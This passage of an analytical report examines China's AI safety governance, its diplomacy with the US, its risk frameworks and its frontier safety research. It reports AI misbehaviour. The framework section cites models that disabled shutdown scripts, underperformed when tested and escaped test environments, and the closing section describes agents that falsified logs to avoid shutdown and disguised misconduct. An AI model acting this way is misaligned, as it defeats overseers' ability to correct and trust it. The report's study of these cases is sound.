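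The next day, Xi Jinping gave his first keynote in the conference's nine years. He offered 5,000 training places over five years for people from developing countries, and cooperation centres with South-East Asian and African states. The new organisation lists safety among its aims, but so far it mostly offers training, computing power and data. Many governments want these more than safety research. The UN gathered over 1,500 submissions for its own AI dialogue that month, in which most non-government groups ranked safety first, while governments ranked building their capacity above it.

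Alvin Wang Graylin, who wrote the report's section on WAICO, sets out two interpretations of the organisation. It could be a rival to the UN that lets China set standards and make poorer countries dependent on it before the UN agrees on anything binding, or it could complement a fund that the UN secretary-general has proposed for much the same purposes. Graylin thinks the first interpretation is right about Beijing's intentions and the second about what the organisation will do.

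WAICO hasn't replaced CnAISDA, which held a closed-door evening workshop two days after WAICO's signing and still claimed to represent China in dealings with other countries' institutes. WAICO couldn't easily take over that role, because neither the United States nor Britain is a founding member. But China's diplomatic effort is going into WAICO, as shown by the attendance of the foreign minister and the UN secretary-general at its signing.

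### The dialogue with the United States

A bigger threat to CnAISDA's role may come from direct talks between the United States and China. Officials discussed AI risks in May 2024, and that November Presidents Xi and Biden agreed that humans should keep control of nuclear weapons. Formal contact on AI safety then stopped for two years, according to Concordia AI's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*.

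The US-China dialogue on AI resumed after President Trump visited China in May 2026. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that talks could start within four to eight weeks and would aim to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. The first session took place about four months later, in September, during a round of trade talks in the United States, according to a commerce ministry announcement reported in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng led the session, according to Wallstreetcn's *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*. Official accounts of the dialogue name these trade negotiators but don't mention CnAISDA.

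Trump and Xi met in Washington later that month and agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. The White House also announced that the dialogue would meet by November, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. ("Super intelligence" is simply Trump's preferred name for AI.)

The two presidents discussed AI again in Shenzhen on 19 November, but the next round of the dialogue was set for 27 November, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. It had not yet taken place as of 21 November. VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) noted that Bessent had described plans for the incident channel on 10 November without saying whether it was working, so its status was also uncertain.

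The Shenzhen meeting produced mostly general promises. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Bessent said the presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions made by AI, and the Chinese state news agency quoted Xi on keeping AI "under human control". Trump announced that the two countries would build "joint guardrails", but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what these would be, when anyone would negotiate them or how they would apply.

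Xiao Qian, of Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, made the case for an incident channel in May. If AI agents belonging to an American company broke into a Chinese power grid, she argued, Beijing might mistake the accident for an attack. This scenario was less hypothetical by November, because OpenAI had admitted that its agents had hacked into websites including an Australian government data portal, as The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* recounts. A government could want a hotline for such cases without believing that an AI system might one day permanently escape human control. The channel is therefore decent evidence that Beijing takes accidents with AI agents seriously, but much weaker evidence that it accepts the more extreme claims about AI risk.

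Chinese leaders' statements to American leaders about AI are also hard to separate from trade. Washington had tightened its restrictions on China's access to AI technology days before the Shenzhen summit. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist quoted in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*, said that China needed to stop the "spiral" of export controls and that it saw Trump as its best option. If Trump wants to talk about guardrails, agreeing with him is an easy way for China to keep him friendly.

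### Fear of the risks or a seat at the table

Observers disagree about China's motives. Some, including the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that regards advanced AI as a threat to human survival, think China is sincerely responding to the risks. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects statements by Chinese officials and scientists as evidence that they want to coordinate. Brian Tse of Concordia AI takes a similar view of China's experts, who he thinks largely agree with American experts about the risks.

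MIRI's strongest evidence is Xi's speech at the 2026 conference. He called on countries to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control" and wanted monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems to keep AI under human control. A leading AI safety researcher joked to Paul Triolo, who contributed to the Asia Society report on the conference, that Xi's comments on safety "could have been written by me". Xi could have promoted a new organisation for developing countries without mentioning loss of control, since most of those countries care more about access to AI.

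Some of the other statements are older than the institutes and the network. In July 2023, months before Bletchley, China's ambassador to the UN compared AI to a "runaway wild horse" and wanted humans to be able to press a stop button at critical moments. Nobody had proposed the network yet, so China can't have said this just to get into it.

But MIRI's memo has a weakness as evidence of motive. It lists only encouraging statements, most of them aimed at foreigners at the UN, at Davos, at summits and in English-language articles. A government that only wanted influence would say the same things to the same audiences. (The memo also dates CnAISDA's founding to June 2025, four months late.) China's ambition to shape global rules for AI is older than the warnings. DigiChina, which described CnAISDA as a bid for a place in international AI discussions, noted that China's 2017 national AI plan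 already said the country would "actively participate" in governing the technology worldwide.

Singer and colleagues give the most convincing account because they separate the scholars' motives from the government's. They think the scholars who founded CnAISDA are genuinely worried about catastrophic risks, and that the government backed them mainly because it wanted to take part in global discussions. The scholars' public record fits this well. Yao, Xue and Zeng were warning about these risks before CnAISDA was founded, and Yao, who has a Turing Award and a public letter of praise from Xi, seems to have little to gain by pretending.

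Graylin heard much the same about the state from people close to China's regulators, who told him that "safety" in practice meant security and control of information. He found that AI companies treated safety as a matter of compliance and that loss of control was largely absent from their priorities, although some safety institutions were paying it more attention. He expected proposals about loss of control to fail with Chinese authorities and ones about hackers and bioweapons to do better. This is hard to reconcile with Xi's speech at the same conference. The speech may have been meant for foreign visitors, or the regulators may not yet have adjusted to it. Graylin was relying on private conversations over a few days, so the people he spoke to may also have been unrepresentative.

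The two explanations lead to different predictions. If the state mainly wants influence, it should keep producing conferences, declarations and English-language websites. If it fears the risks, it should eventually spend money or make sacrifices at home, for example by giving a Chinese body the staff and authority to test frontier models for loss of control and delay the ones that fail.

In June 2025, Singer and colleagues proposed a test of this kind, based on whether top leaders engaged seriously with frontier safety at the next month's Shanghai conference and whether concrete commitments followed. The results were mostly disappointing. Premier Li said much the same as the year before, according to the official summary, and the revised company pledge was vague about frontier risks. Xi's appearance in 2026 was a better result for engagement by top leaders. CnAISDA itself has met neither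 standard for a substantial commitment, since nobody has reported that it has gained a budget, a staff or any power over developers.

The motives can also change. An official who adopts the language of AI safety to get into a meeting may hear persuasive arguments there. And once a government has said publicly that AI must stay under human control, scholars like Xue can cite that statement when they ask for rules.

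### Where the Chinese side disagrees

Chinese institutions are not just repeating the Western field, since they dispute proposals that are unwelcome to them. In a 2025 article introducing CnAISDA to English-speaking readers, Fu Ying challenged Yoshua Bengio, with whom she had signed IDAIS statements, on open models. Bengio has warned that releasing increasingly powerful models openly could lead to catastrophe. Fu accepted that open models may be easier to misuse but argued that their transparency makes problems easier to find.

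In a May 2026 article summarised by Concordia AI, Cai Cuihong of Fudan University favoured sharing information about safety incidents and test methods with the United States, and included loss of control among the subjects for cooperation. But she said that China wouldn't accept being "folded passively" into rules that Washington had written alone, and that safety mustn't become an excuse for restricting open-source models or scientific exchange. Chinese policymakers largely see AI as powerful but governable, according to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), while the American debate is about whether it could threaten humanity.

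These disagreements make wholesale copying a poor description of what happened, but they tend to align with Chinese interests. Fu defended open models, which China's leading developers release. Cai warned against using safety to justify restrictions, and American export controls hurt Chinese companies. Both may be right, but someone who knew only China's interests could have predicted their positions.

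The same difficulty affects any Chinese response to American laboratories that propose slowing AI development. Several people told Graylin that if Washington really cared about safety, it would let Chinese laboratories have more computing power, since those short of it are more likely to cut corners on testing. They also doubted that the United States would keep its side of an agreement. People who think this way could easily see a slowdown proposed by the leading companies as a plan to keep their lead. Beijing's hostility to such a proposal would show that it doesn't adopt whatever the Western field recommends, but it would be little evidence of whether officials believe the risks are real, because officials who fear losing control of AI and officials who find that fear absurd would both have reason to reject the proposal.

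Some Chinese warnings clearly draw on evidence from elsewhere. The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, one of the country's oldest foreign policy think tanks, warned in May 2026 that loss of control over AI could cause nuclear, biological and financial crises. As evidence that AI was advancing rapidly, it cited Anthropic's Mythos model and the international safety report that Bengio chairs. If the report has misjudged how fast AI is advancing, the think tank has probably made the same mistake.

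## Government frameworks, standards and official rankings of risk

Domestic rules are usually better evidence of what the Chinese government believes than officials' conference warnings about loss of control, which can be made without changing anything at home. When officials write rules, they have to spell out the danger, and companies may have to spend money obeying them. Since 2024, Chinese regulators and standards bodies have written most of the field's main risks into official documents, but they have been most explicit about extreme risks in non-binding ones.

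### Which documents bind

National law is the most binding of China's measures but so far the least detailed on AI risk. On 28 October 2025, China revised its 2017 Cybersecurity Law to add Article 20, which commits the state to supporting AI research, improving ethics guidelines, and strengthening risk monitoring and safety oversight. According to Concordia AI's newsletter AI Safety in China, the article creates no new obligations for developers and doesn't directly address any specific risk, including hacking. China has no general AI law, but a foreign ministry official told a UN meeting in August 2026 that research into broader legislation was speeding up, The Straits Times reported.

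Regulations from the ministries and the cyberspace regulator bind companies but mostly concern everyday harms. AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* describes two regulations from April 2026. One bans companies from offering virtual partners to minors, and the other requires universities and companies to set up ethics committees to review AI projects.

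Standards are harder to classify because some are mandatory and others become so in practice. Developers must file a model with the cyberspace regulator before legally launching it, and the China Media Project points out that the model must first meet the regulator's standards.

The AI Safety Governance Framework from TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, is advisory, so a company can ignore it without breaking a rule. Geopolitechs calls it a "toolbox", not a new hard law. It still matters because other rules draw on it. OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, a Korean commentary, describes a chain from the framework to national standards, then rules for each industry, and finally companies' own procedures.

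| Document | Date | Force | Severe risks it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity Law, Article 20 | October 2025 | Law, but no new duties for developers | None by name |
| Rules on AI companions | April 2026 | Binding | None; mainly emotional harm |
| Policy on AI agents | May 2026 | Government policy with requirements for developers | "Operational loss of control" |
| National standard on agent safety | Still in drafting in September 2026 | Mandatory once in force | Not yet settled |
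| AI Safety Governance Framework | 2024, 2025 and 2026 | Advisory | Weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control |
| Guidelines on AI emergencies | September 2025 | Advisory | Cyberattacks, briefly |

### Loss of control in the three frameworks

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework Version 1.0*, published on 9 September 2024, lists loss of control last among its risks, under ethics. According to The Standard's summary of the passage, the framework says it can't be ruled out that a future AI might obtain resources, replicate itself, become self-aware and seek power, and so compete with humans for control.

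Two parts of this scenario, replication and power-seeking, were also among the red lines that Chinese and Western scientists had signed in Beijing six months earlier, but self-awareness was not. The drafters probably knew the same arguments as the scientists, but they don't seem to have copied the list.

Version 2.0 followed on 15 September 2025. It now described a scenario in which an AI's intelligence makes a sudden "leap" before it acquires resources and seeks power. It also added the principle of "trusted application, preventing loss of control", which an expert commentary on the regulator's website later explained was meant to guard against threats to human survival. Geopolitechs lists kill switches and ways to roll a model back to an earlier version among the new practical measures.

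TC260 released its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) on 14 September 2026. The regulator guided the work, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), and its data and technology centre was among the drafting bodies. The framework's preface states that AI has begun to improve itself recursively, in a "self-accelerating" way, and that its speed and direction might exceed human foresight and control. The summary printed with Thorbecke's *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026) says that AI "may" show this trend, but the Chinese wording, 已显现出, means that the trend has already appeared.

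The more important change is in the list of risks. Escape from human control is still there as a possible future consequence of AI for society. But the drafters now also list misbehaviour as a defect of present-day models, in the same group as hallucination (making things up). Models may take system permissions without authorisation, deceive the people testing them, hide their abilities or refuse instructions. A separate box gives three examples:

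- models that altered or disabled a shutdown script so that they could carry on with a task
- models that did worse on purpose when they noticed they were being tested
- models that broke out of a test environment and into real outside systems to improve their scores

In two years, loss of control went from a remote possibility to something with recorded early examples. These examples make this version of the framework more persuasive than the first, which rested on speculation, but they don't make it independent of the West. The drafters attribute them to "industry reports" and claim no tests of their own, and the last example closely matches the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents two months earlier. Any errors in the foreign reports would therefore carry over into the framework.

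Version 3.0 is also not independent of China's leaders. Its principle on loss of control calls for technical monitoring, risk warnings and emergency response so that AI always remains under human control. Xi Jinping had called for almost exactly this in a speech in Shanghai in July. A committee under the regulator's guidance could hardly have left it out, so the speech and the principle shouldn't count as two separate endorsements.

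The document concedes that people can remove or weaken the safeguards on open-source models, and that nobody can repair every copy once a model is released. This passage is better evidence because it is awkward for Chinese industry, whose leading developers release their models this way. The document also criticises closed models for being hard to audit from outside, and it calls the promotion of AI innovation the "first priority".

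### Weapons and cyberattacks

Version 1.0 of the framework already included the danger that AI could help malicious people obtain knowledge of nuclear, biological or chemical weapons, and Version 2.0 described how that might happen. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), Version 2.0 contains perhaps the Chinese government's most detailed acknowledgement that AI models inevitably absorb knowledge with both civilian and military uses. It raises concerns about models that can look up outside documents as well as recall their training, and recommends keeping sensitive material on weapons and missiles out of the training data. Seven months later, the scientists who signed the IDAIS statement in London asked developers of open models for much the same thing.

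The wording used for this danger could mislead anyone who searches Chinese documents for key phrases. "Loss of control over knowledge and capabilities" of such weapons, a phrase China Daily also reported, means that states could lose control of the knowledge, not that people could lose control of an AI.

Other official bodies have covered AI risks less consistently. In November 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, published a white paper on arms control that called the risks involving AI and dual-use chemicals "increasingly prominent". Its sections on nuclear, biological and cyber threats didn't mention risks from AI, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China. According to the newsletter, the mention of chemicals was probably meant mainly to advertise a workshop on AI and chemical safety that China had recently co-hosted. Somebody who had thought hard about AI and weapons probably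 wouldn't single out chemicals, since people in the field worry at least as much about engineered diseases.

Version 3.0 has a separate heading for cyberattacks, which covers three dangers. The first is that AI lets unskilled people launch complex attacks, and the second is that defences built on fixed rules can't keep up. The third is that an agent with a legitimate task attacks, on its own initiative, a system that stands in its way. This falls between misuse and loss of control, because no human intends the attack but the agent is still carrying out its assigned task.

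### Rules for agents

Chinese officials had their own reasons to worry about AI agents, which can use software and carry out long tasks with little supervision. In early 2026 an agent program called OpenClaw spread rapidly in China. The industry ministry warned of security flaws through its vulnerability database in February. In March the national cybersecurity emergency team warned that OpenClaw could misread what users wanted, or leak their data by obeying instructions hidden on a web page. The Ministry of State Security then published a "Safe Lobster Farming Manual", named after the program's nickname. *AI Safety in China #26* reported that the title drew over a million views on one social network.

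In May, the cyberspace regulator and two other bodies issued a policy on agents that names "operational loss of control" as a security risk. It requires developers to get better at detecting, intervening in, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents. Developers must also guard against poisoned data, manipulated algorithms and system vulnerabilities. Under the policy, users should know what an agent has decided on its own and keep the final say.

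This is the nearest thing China has to a rule against loss of control, but the word "operational" narrows it considerably. An agent that misunderstands an instruction and deletes a company's files counts as out of control in this sense, even if someone can stop it a minute later. The duty is also weak, because a requirement to improve one's ability to block bad behaviour is hard to enforce unless someone specifies how good that ability must be.

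A mandatory standard could supply the missing number. China has begun drafting one on agent safety, which Brian Tse of Concordia AI told Reuters would be the first in the world. It may have a similar emphasis to TC260's 90-page report on agents, published in the spring, which identifies 11 threats to how agents perceive, plan, remember and act, and proposes eight new standards. Most of the threats are practical, such as leaked data and unauthorised use of tools. Some of the countermeasures, including limits on an agent's autonomy and ways for people to intervene, would also help against a system that resisted control.

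Version 3.0 of the framework has an appendix on agents that fits this pattern. OhmyNews compares the appendix to personnel management. Each agent gets an identity and only the permissions it needs, a human approves its riskiest actions, and the operator cancels its credentials when the agent is taken out of service. These controls would limit the damage from a confused or hijacked agent, but would do less about a capable agent that was trying to get around the rules, as the drafters say some models have.

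### A working group with other things to do first

TC260 set up its AI safety working group, WG9, on 20 March 2026, with Zhou Bowen of the Shanghai AI Laboratory as chair. Wei Kai, one of his four deputies, works at CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank, and signed the IDAIS statement in Shanghai. The other three come from the cybersecurity emergency team, a research institute of the police ministry, and a centre that evaluates the security of information technology. At the first meeting, Zhou called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance" and for countries to recognise each other's safety tests.

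The work plan that TC260 published four days later has six priorities: grading the security of AI applications, assessing organisations' security capabilities, AI that imitates people, agents, guardrails, and data protection. None explicitly covers weapons or loss of control, though the work on agents and guardrails could touch on both. The plan covers only 2026, and it makes sense for a new group to start with standards that companies need now. Still, having a chair who cares about frontier risk doesn't guarantee that the committee will write standards about it. Concordia AI has since joined the group, so its newsletter now covers a body that Concordia AI belongs to.

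### CAICT's ranking

CAICT has published a view on which risks deserve attention first, which is rarer than a list of risks. In a 58-page report from November 2025, its researchers proposed ranking risks by the severity of the harm, its likelihood, and the maturity of the technology behind it. AI Safety in China gives the results.

| Priority | Severity | Likelihood | Maturity of the technology | Example |
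|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | High | Already visible in current systems | None given |
| Medium | Relatively low | High | High | Chatbots in some industries leaking data |
| Medium-low | Very high | Low in the near term | Low | Artificial general intelligence becoming self-aware and escaping control |
| Low | Limited in scope | Not specified | Often at the proof-of-concept stage | Experimental uses of AI in new fields |

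Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. CAICT accepts that losing control of it would be extremely bad, and recommends long-term monitoring and technical preparation. But it doesn't think the danger is close, so it endorses the part of the field's central claim about severity and doubts much of the part about timing.

Many Western safety researchers would object to the method. Suppose a leak is certain to harm a million people, while a loss of control has a 1% chance of harming a billion. The second risk has ten times the expected number of victims, but CAICT's method could easily rank it lower. The method also marks down distant risks twice. It ranks loss of control over AGI lower because it is unlikely soon, and lower again because the technology is immature, though the immaturity is largely why it is unlikely. In CAICT's defence,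 money spent guarding against a system nobody has built may be wasted, and a regulator already dealing with leaking chatbots can't prioritise every risk.

The ranking is still some of the best evidence of independent thinking in the Chinese record. CAICT's researchers evidently read foreign work. ChinAI, which translated part of the report, found that they cited a German study of attacks on chatbots, an international list of software vulnerabilities and Stanford University's AI Index. They used this material but gave the field's most dramatic risk a lower priority than data leaks, which an organisation importing Western priorities wouldn't have done.

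But the low priority given to loss of control may reflect the interests of the industry ministry, where one of the report's four authors came from. The ministry oversees CAICT and wants Chinese companies to adopt AI quickly, so the ranking suits it because it places few demands on developers today. The report also leaves out weapons, which a considered ranking should at least have included. The omission is odd because CAICT's president had warned about them in Shanghai four months earlier.

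The ranking may already be out of date. CAICT made it eight months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and has since added loss of control to its model tests. Those agents were not AGI, so CAICT could keep its ranking and treat the break-in as a separate, more urgent risk. Version 3.0 seems to take roughly this approach, since it lists the misbehaviour of current models separately from the eventual escape of AI from human control.

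Beijing has also acknowledged the danger without accepting the slowdown that American companies proposed. In September 2026, after the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI called for slower development, a China Daily editorial described their position as a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance, according to CNA. The editorial appeared on the day TC260 released version 3.0 of its framework. ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026) reported that a foreign ministry spokesman cited the new framework a day later and spoke of safeguards to stop AI "getting out of control". The framework's tone calls for a little caution because it also served as a reply to the Americans.

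### Is it really about political control?

Critics say that all this misses the main purpose of Chinese rules on *anquan* (the word for both safety and security), which is to protect the Communist Party. The China Media Project cites the regulator's testing standards, which took effect in November 2025 and require developers to update their bank of test questions every month. A set of sample questions shows what can violate "core socialist values". In these questions, advocacy of human rights is classed as a possible threat to state power, and negative foreign opinion of China as a possible risk to national security. Academic research and public art can count as terrorism or extremism.

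The standards seem to work. The China Media Project asked three Chinese models, in English, to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. The models from Zhipu and DeepSeek named none and praised the government's protection of ethnic cultures. Alibaba's suggested some, but also recommended official initiatives and stressed national unity. Colville, who wrote the analysis, considers this worse than a distraction from safety, because an AI that helps an authoritarian state shape what people believe is itself a catastrophic risk on some definitions.

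CAICT's researchers acknowledged that foreign safety tests tend to emphasise frontier risks and malicious intentions, while Chinese tests concentrate on whether a model complies with China's laws, policies and values.

If the critics are right about the governance framework too, political content should dominate it. Version 1.0 lists 26 risks, which fall into three groups:

| Group | Number | Share | Risks |
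|---|---|---|---|
| Content control | 3 | 12% | Harmful or illegal content; "information cocoons"; cognitive warfare |
| Ordinary product safety | 20 | 77% | Opaque models; bias; fragile models; theft and tampering; unreliable output; adversarial attacks; illegal data collection; bad or poisoned training data; poor labelling; data leaks; backdoors; insecure computing infrastructure; supply chains; deceptive fakes; leaks by users; flaws in reused models; economic and social disruption; ordinary crime; discrimination and unequal access; strain on the social order |
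| Frontier risk | 3 | 12% | Cyberattacks; weapons and other dual-use technology; loss of control |

The shares don't add up to 100% because of rounding, and a few of the "ordinary" risks are social ones. Some entries could be classified differently. The entries on training data and the social order both have a political side, and counting them as content control would raise that category to five risks, or 19%. The entry on ordinary crime also covers terrorism, so a generous reader might count it as a fourth frontier risk, raising that category to 15%. On any reasonable sorting, at least 17 of the 26 are risks that a software engineer or consumer regulator in any country would worry about.

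The objection therefore misdescribes this framework, but so would a claim that the framework is mainly about frontier risk. Version 3.0 looks similarly mixed. OhmyNews found that it covers all the catastrophic risks in the American debate, along with threats to ideological security and cultural diversity. It also lists other countries' export controls as a safety risk because they can cut off supplies of chips and software, a concern that did not come from the Western safety field.

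However, counting entries gives a vague worry the same weight as a test that a company must pass. The critics have a much stronger case once that difference is considered. The framework is advisory, while testing with the question bank is part of what the law requires before a launch. TC260's guidelines on AI emergencies also support the critics. The committee published them one week after version 2.0 of the framework, which described an AI seizing resources and power. The guidelines' example of an emergency in the most serious of four classes is large-scale AI misinformation that threatens national security. They don't mention loss of control, and they cover misuse only briefly, in the form of hacking.

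### One system for both purposes

A regime built for censorship can also make AI safer in the sense that AI safety researchers mean. To keep banned political content out of a chatbot, a company has to filter its training data, test the model with hostile questions, train it to refuse, and report to a regulator who can block its release. Each of these steps would also help keep out instructions for making a nerve agent. China used its power to block releases in 2023, when companies held back chatbots for months while the regulator finished its rules on generative AI, and few Western governments have shown that they can delay releases across a whole industry.

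Chinese safety rules can be useful despite their political motive, and someone who only wants fewer dangerous models may not care much why they were written. The motive matters more to someone who wants to know what Chinese officials believe. Officials would have built most of this regulatory system for censorship anyway, so its existence is very weak evidence that they take frontier risk seriously. The parts that don't serve censorship are stronger evidence. One example is a warning about models that disable their own shutdown scripts, which isn't needed to stop a chatbot from discussing Taiwan.

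The tests also suit some dangers better than others. Two thousand questions can show whether a model will explain how to make a poison, but not whether an agent will break out of its test environment halfway through a long task. Wang Zhiwei, of the regulator's data and technology centre, said that there was still no routine professional testing of safety guardrails, and no tests for contaminated training data or backdoors in open-source components, according to CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026). Another expert interviewed for the same report said that China had built an assessment system in which companies assess themselves, outside testers verify the results and regulators make spot checks.

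Another problem is that Chinese AI rules mostly apply to companies that provide services to the public. Leading Chinese legal scholars and staff from Alibaba and DeepSeek wrote in *Science* that the rules exempt scientific research and the open release of models, according to a summary by AI Safety in China. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test, before there was any service to regulate. Checks before a public launch would come too late to prevent a similar incident in a Chinese laboratory.

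As a remedy, Zhou Hui, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences who co-wrote the article, has proposed that the law let the State Council suspend both the development and the deployment of an AI system if the danger is extreme enough. That would be a binding rule aimed at the field's worst fear. Zhou admits that Chinese lawyers disagree on whether the country needs a comprehensive AI law, and in April 2026 state media published two articles arguing against passing one yet.

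## Frontier safety research by Chinese laboratories and universities

The examples of misbehaving AI in China's 2026 governance framework come from other people's tests. Chinese researchers can run such tests themselves, and a growing number do. Their experiments could support the field's claims better than signed statements or anything else in the Chinese record, because a laboratory that repeats a Western experiment on deceptive AI may find no deception.

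Suppose a Western laboratory reports that models deceive the people testing them, and a Chinese laboratory repeats the experiment. The Chinese laboratory has a 0.8 chance of finding the effect if it is real, and a 0.1 chance if the first result was a fluke. (These figures are invented, like the ones for the panels.) A successful replication then multiplies by 8 the odds that the effect is real, whereas an independent panel's endorsement tripled them. A failed replication divides the odds by 4.5.

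The ratio of 8 assumes that readers also hear about failures. If five laboratories try and the public learns only that at least one succeeded, the ratio drops to about 2.4, because that outcome is almost certain if the effect is real but still has a 0.41 chance if the effect is a fluke. A replication can also repeat the original study's mistakes if it uses the same test.

Experiments also address narrower claims than statements do. No test of today's models can show whether a future system would permanently escape human control. The research mostly provides evidence on whether current models misbehave in particular ways and whether particular safeguards work.

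### How much research there is

The best count comes from Concordia AI's database of Chinese papers on frontier safety. *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) reported an average of nearly 15 papers a month over the previous six months, up from 6 a month in the seven months before that. The database had over 700 papers by the end of November 2025, according to AI Safety in China, which implies about 30 a month between the 2024 report and that date. *Nathan Goes to China*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast episode about a trip in July 2026, put the latest rate at 50 to 60 a month.

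| Period | Papers a month |
|---|---|
| April to October 2023 | 6 |
| November 2023 to April 2024 | Nearly 15 |
| May 2024 to November 2025 | About 30 (calculated from the total) |
| Mid-2026 | 50 to 60 |

The podcast's host, Nathan Labenz, describes this as a more than tenfold rise from a couple of papers a month in 2023. Using Concordia AI's own figure for 2023, the rise is between eightfold and tenfold, which is still very fast. (Anthropic sponsors the podcast, but Labenz paid for the trip himself.)

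Concordia AI's database covers papers with a substantial contribution from Chinese authors that study frontier models, which in practice means large general-purpose models or AI for scientific research. It includes preprints, so some of the papers won't have been peer reviewed. Research on smaller models is excluded, even if it is relevant to safety. This particularly affects interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, because much of that work uses small models. The exclusion partly explains why Concordia AI found relatively little Chinese interpretability research in 2024.

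Concordia AI sorted the papers into categories inspired by the work of Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety in San Francisco. It chose the papers before sorting them, so the categories didn't affect which ones were included. But it looked for work relevant to frontier AI safety, a subject that Western researchers had largely defined. A Chinese paper about a danger that nobody in the West had named would be easy to miss, so the database will make Chinese and Western interests look somewhat more alike than they are.

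Nobody seems to have made a comparable count for the West. Labenz guesses that the United States and other English-speaking countries produce somewhere between 50 and a few hundred safety papers a month. If "a few hundred" means 300, Chinese output is anywhere from a sixth of theirs to about the same. Across AI research as a whole, Chinese output exceeded that of the United States, the EU and Britain combined, according to an analysis by the research company Digital Science cited in Digital Watch's *Report shows China outpacing the US and EU in AI research*. So safety probably takes up a smaller share of AI research in China than in the English-speaking countries, but it's hard to be sure because the comparison relies on Labenz's guess.

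A lack of talent is not what limits frontier safety research in China. Blockport's *US-China AI Gap Narrows; Safety Benchmarks Lag* (2026), a summary of Stanford's AI Index, reports that China's share of the 100 most-cited AI papers rose from 33 in 2021 to 41 in 2024.

Growth in the number of papers is weak evidence for the field's claims, just as it is in the West. China has no donor like Coefficient Giving to explain the increase, but language models became the most fashionable subject in computer science over the same period, and more research on them means more research on their faults. Some experts may also comment or publish on AI safety to place themselves in a global class of "farsighted technical visionaries", as the blog post *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* suggests. This is a bigger problem for statements than for experiments, because a good experiment gives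 the same result whether someone runs it for their reputation or out of fear, and other people can check it.

### Who does it

In 2024 Concordia AI identified 11 key Chinese groups doing frontier safety research. It counted a group if one of its members was among the last two or three people named on at least three frontier safety papers, since people in those positions usually direct the research. Most of the groups were at universities, and most were in Beijing or Shanghai.

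In eight of the 11, at least one of the leading safety authors had won or been nominated for a major conference prize, or ranked among the most-cited 2% of scientists in their subfield. Concordia AI took this as a sign that the safety work would be good. This is a reasonable rough guide, but the honours covered whole careers and may have had nothing to do with safety.

Some of the groups on the list, including Microsoft Research Asia and ByteDance's Responsible AI team, are only loosely Chinese. Microsoft Research Asia belongs to an American company, and Concordia AI left ByteDance off its map of Chinese research locations because researchers based in the United States had done the relevant work.

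| Institution | Main safety subjects |
|---|---|
| Peking University | Alignment (making models act as people intend), especially under Yang Yaodong; removing dangerous knowledge from models |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | Risk evaluation, safety benchmarks, systems that monitor agents |
| Fudan University | Self-replication, automated tests of agents, safe use of tools, watermarking |
| Tsinghua University | Attacks on models that read images and on groups of agents; safety of chatbots; risks that arise during training |
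| Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, headed by Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences | Limiting the damage that further training does to a model's safeguards |
| Company teams (ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent) | Unlearning, watermarking, reward hacking, risks in training |

According to ChinaTalk, the Shanghai AI Laboratory produced roughly one in ten of the papers in the database, more than any other source. It has a dedicated safety programme but also trains its own general-purpose models, the InternLM series. Because about nine-tenths of the papers come from elsewhere, one director's enthusiasm can't explain the whole literature, though it might explain a cluster of signatures from one institute.

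The absence of independent non-profits in China affects what researchers study. In the West, a young researcher can join a small organisation and spend years on an idea that no company or government cares about yet. ChinaTalk argues that China's state-centred system is more credentialed and hierarchical, which makes that kind of career harder. Chinese safety papers tend to be conventional computer science, with a benchmark, a method and a table of scores. This has some benefit for confirming the field's claims, because a table of scores is easier to check than a speculative essay.

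### Agents under pressure

Western groups such as Apollo Research and Palisade Research have studied whether AI models deceive people or resist being shut down. Researchers at Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications and the phone company China Mobile investigated similar behaviour in ten frontier models. According to AI Safety in China, they gave agents tasks that could be completed only by acting maliciously. With eight of the ten models, the agents misbehaved more than 65% of the time.

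The researchers identified two main triggers. An agent that perceived it might be shut down would falsify logs and hide errors to keep running, and an agent that served a particular person or organisation would bend the rules to advance that client's interests.

This comes close to repeating a Western result. A different team reached the same finding with its own scenarios, which in some ways is better than repeating the exact experiment, because a quirk in one laboratory's prompts is unlikely to explain both results. In these dilemmas, however, an honest agent could only fail at its task, and developers train agents to finish tasks. The experiment shows what models do when honesty and success conflict, but the 65% figure is weak evidence of how often they would misbehave in ordinary use, where the two usually don't conflict.

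The same researchers found that better reasoning changed how agents misbehaved, from strategic deception to open rule-breaking that they rationalised, but didn't make them behave better. A team at Fudan University found a different pattern using its system AutoControl Arena, which automatically builds test environments with real code for the files and databases and a language model for the dialogue. Weaker agents caused harm through incompetence, while stronger ones learned to disguise their misbehaviour as legitimate work.

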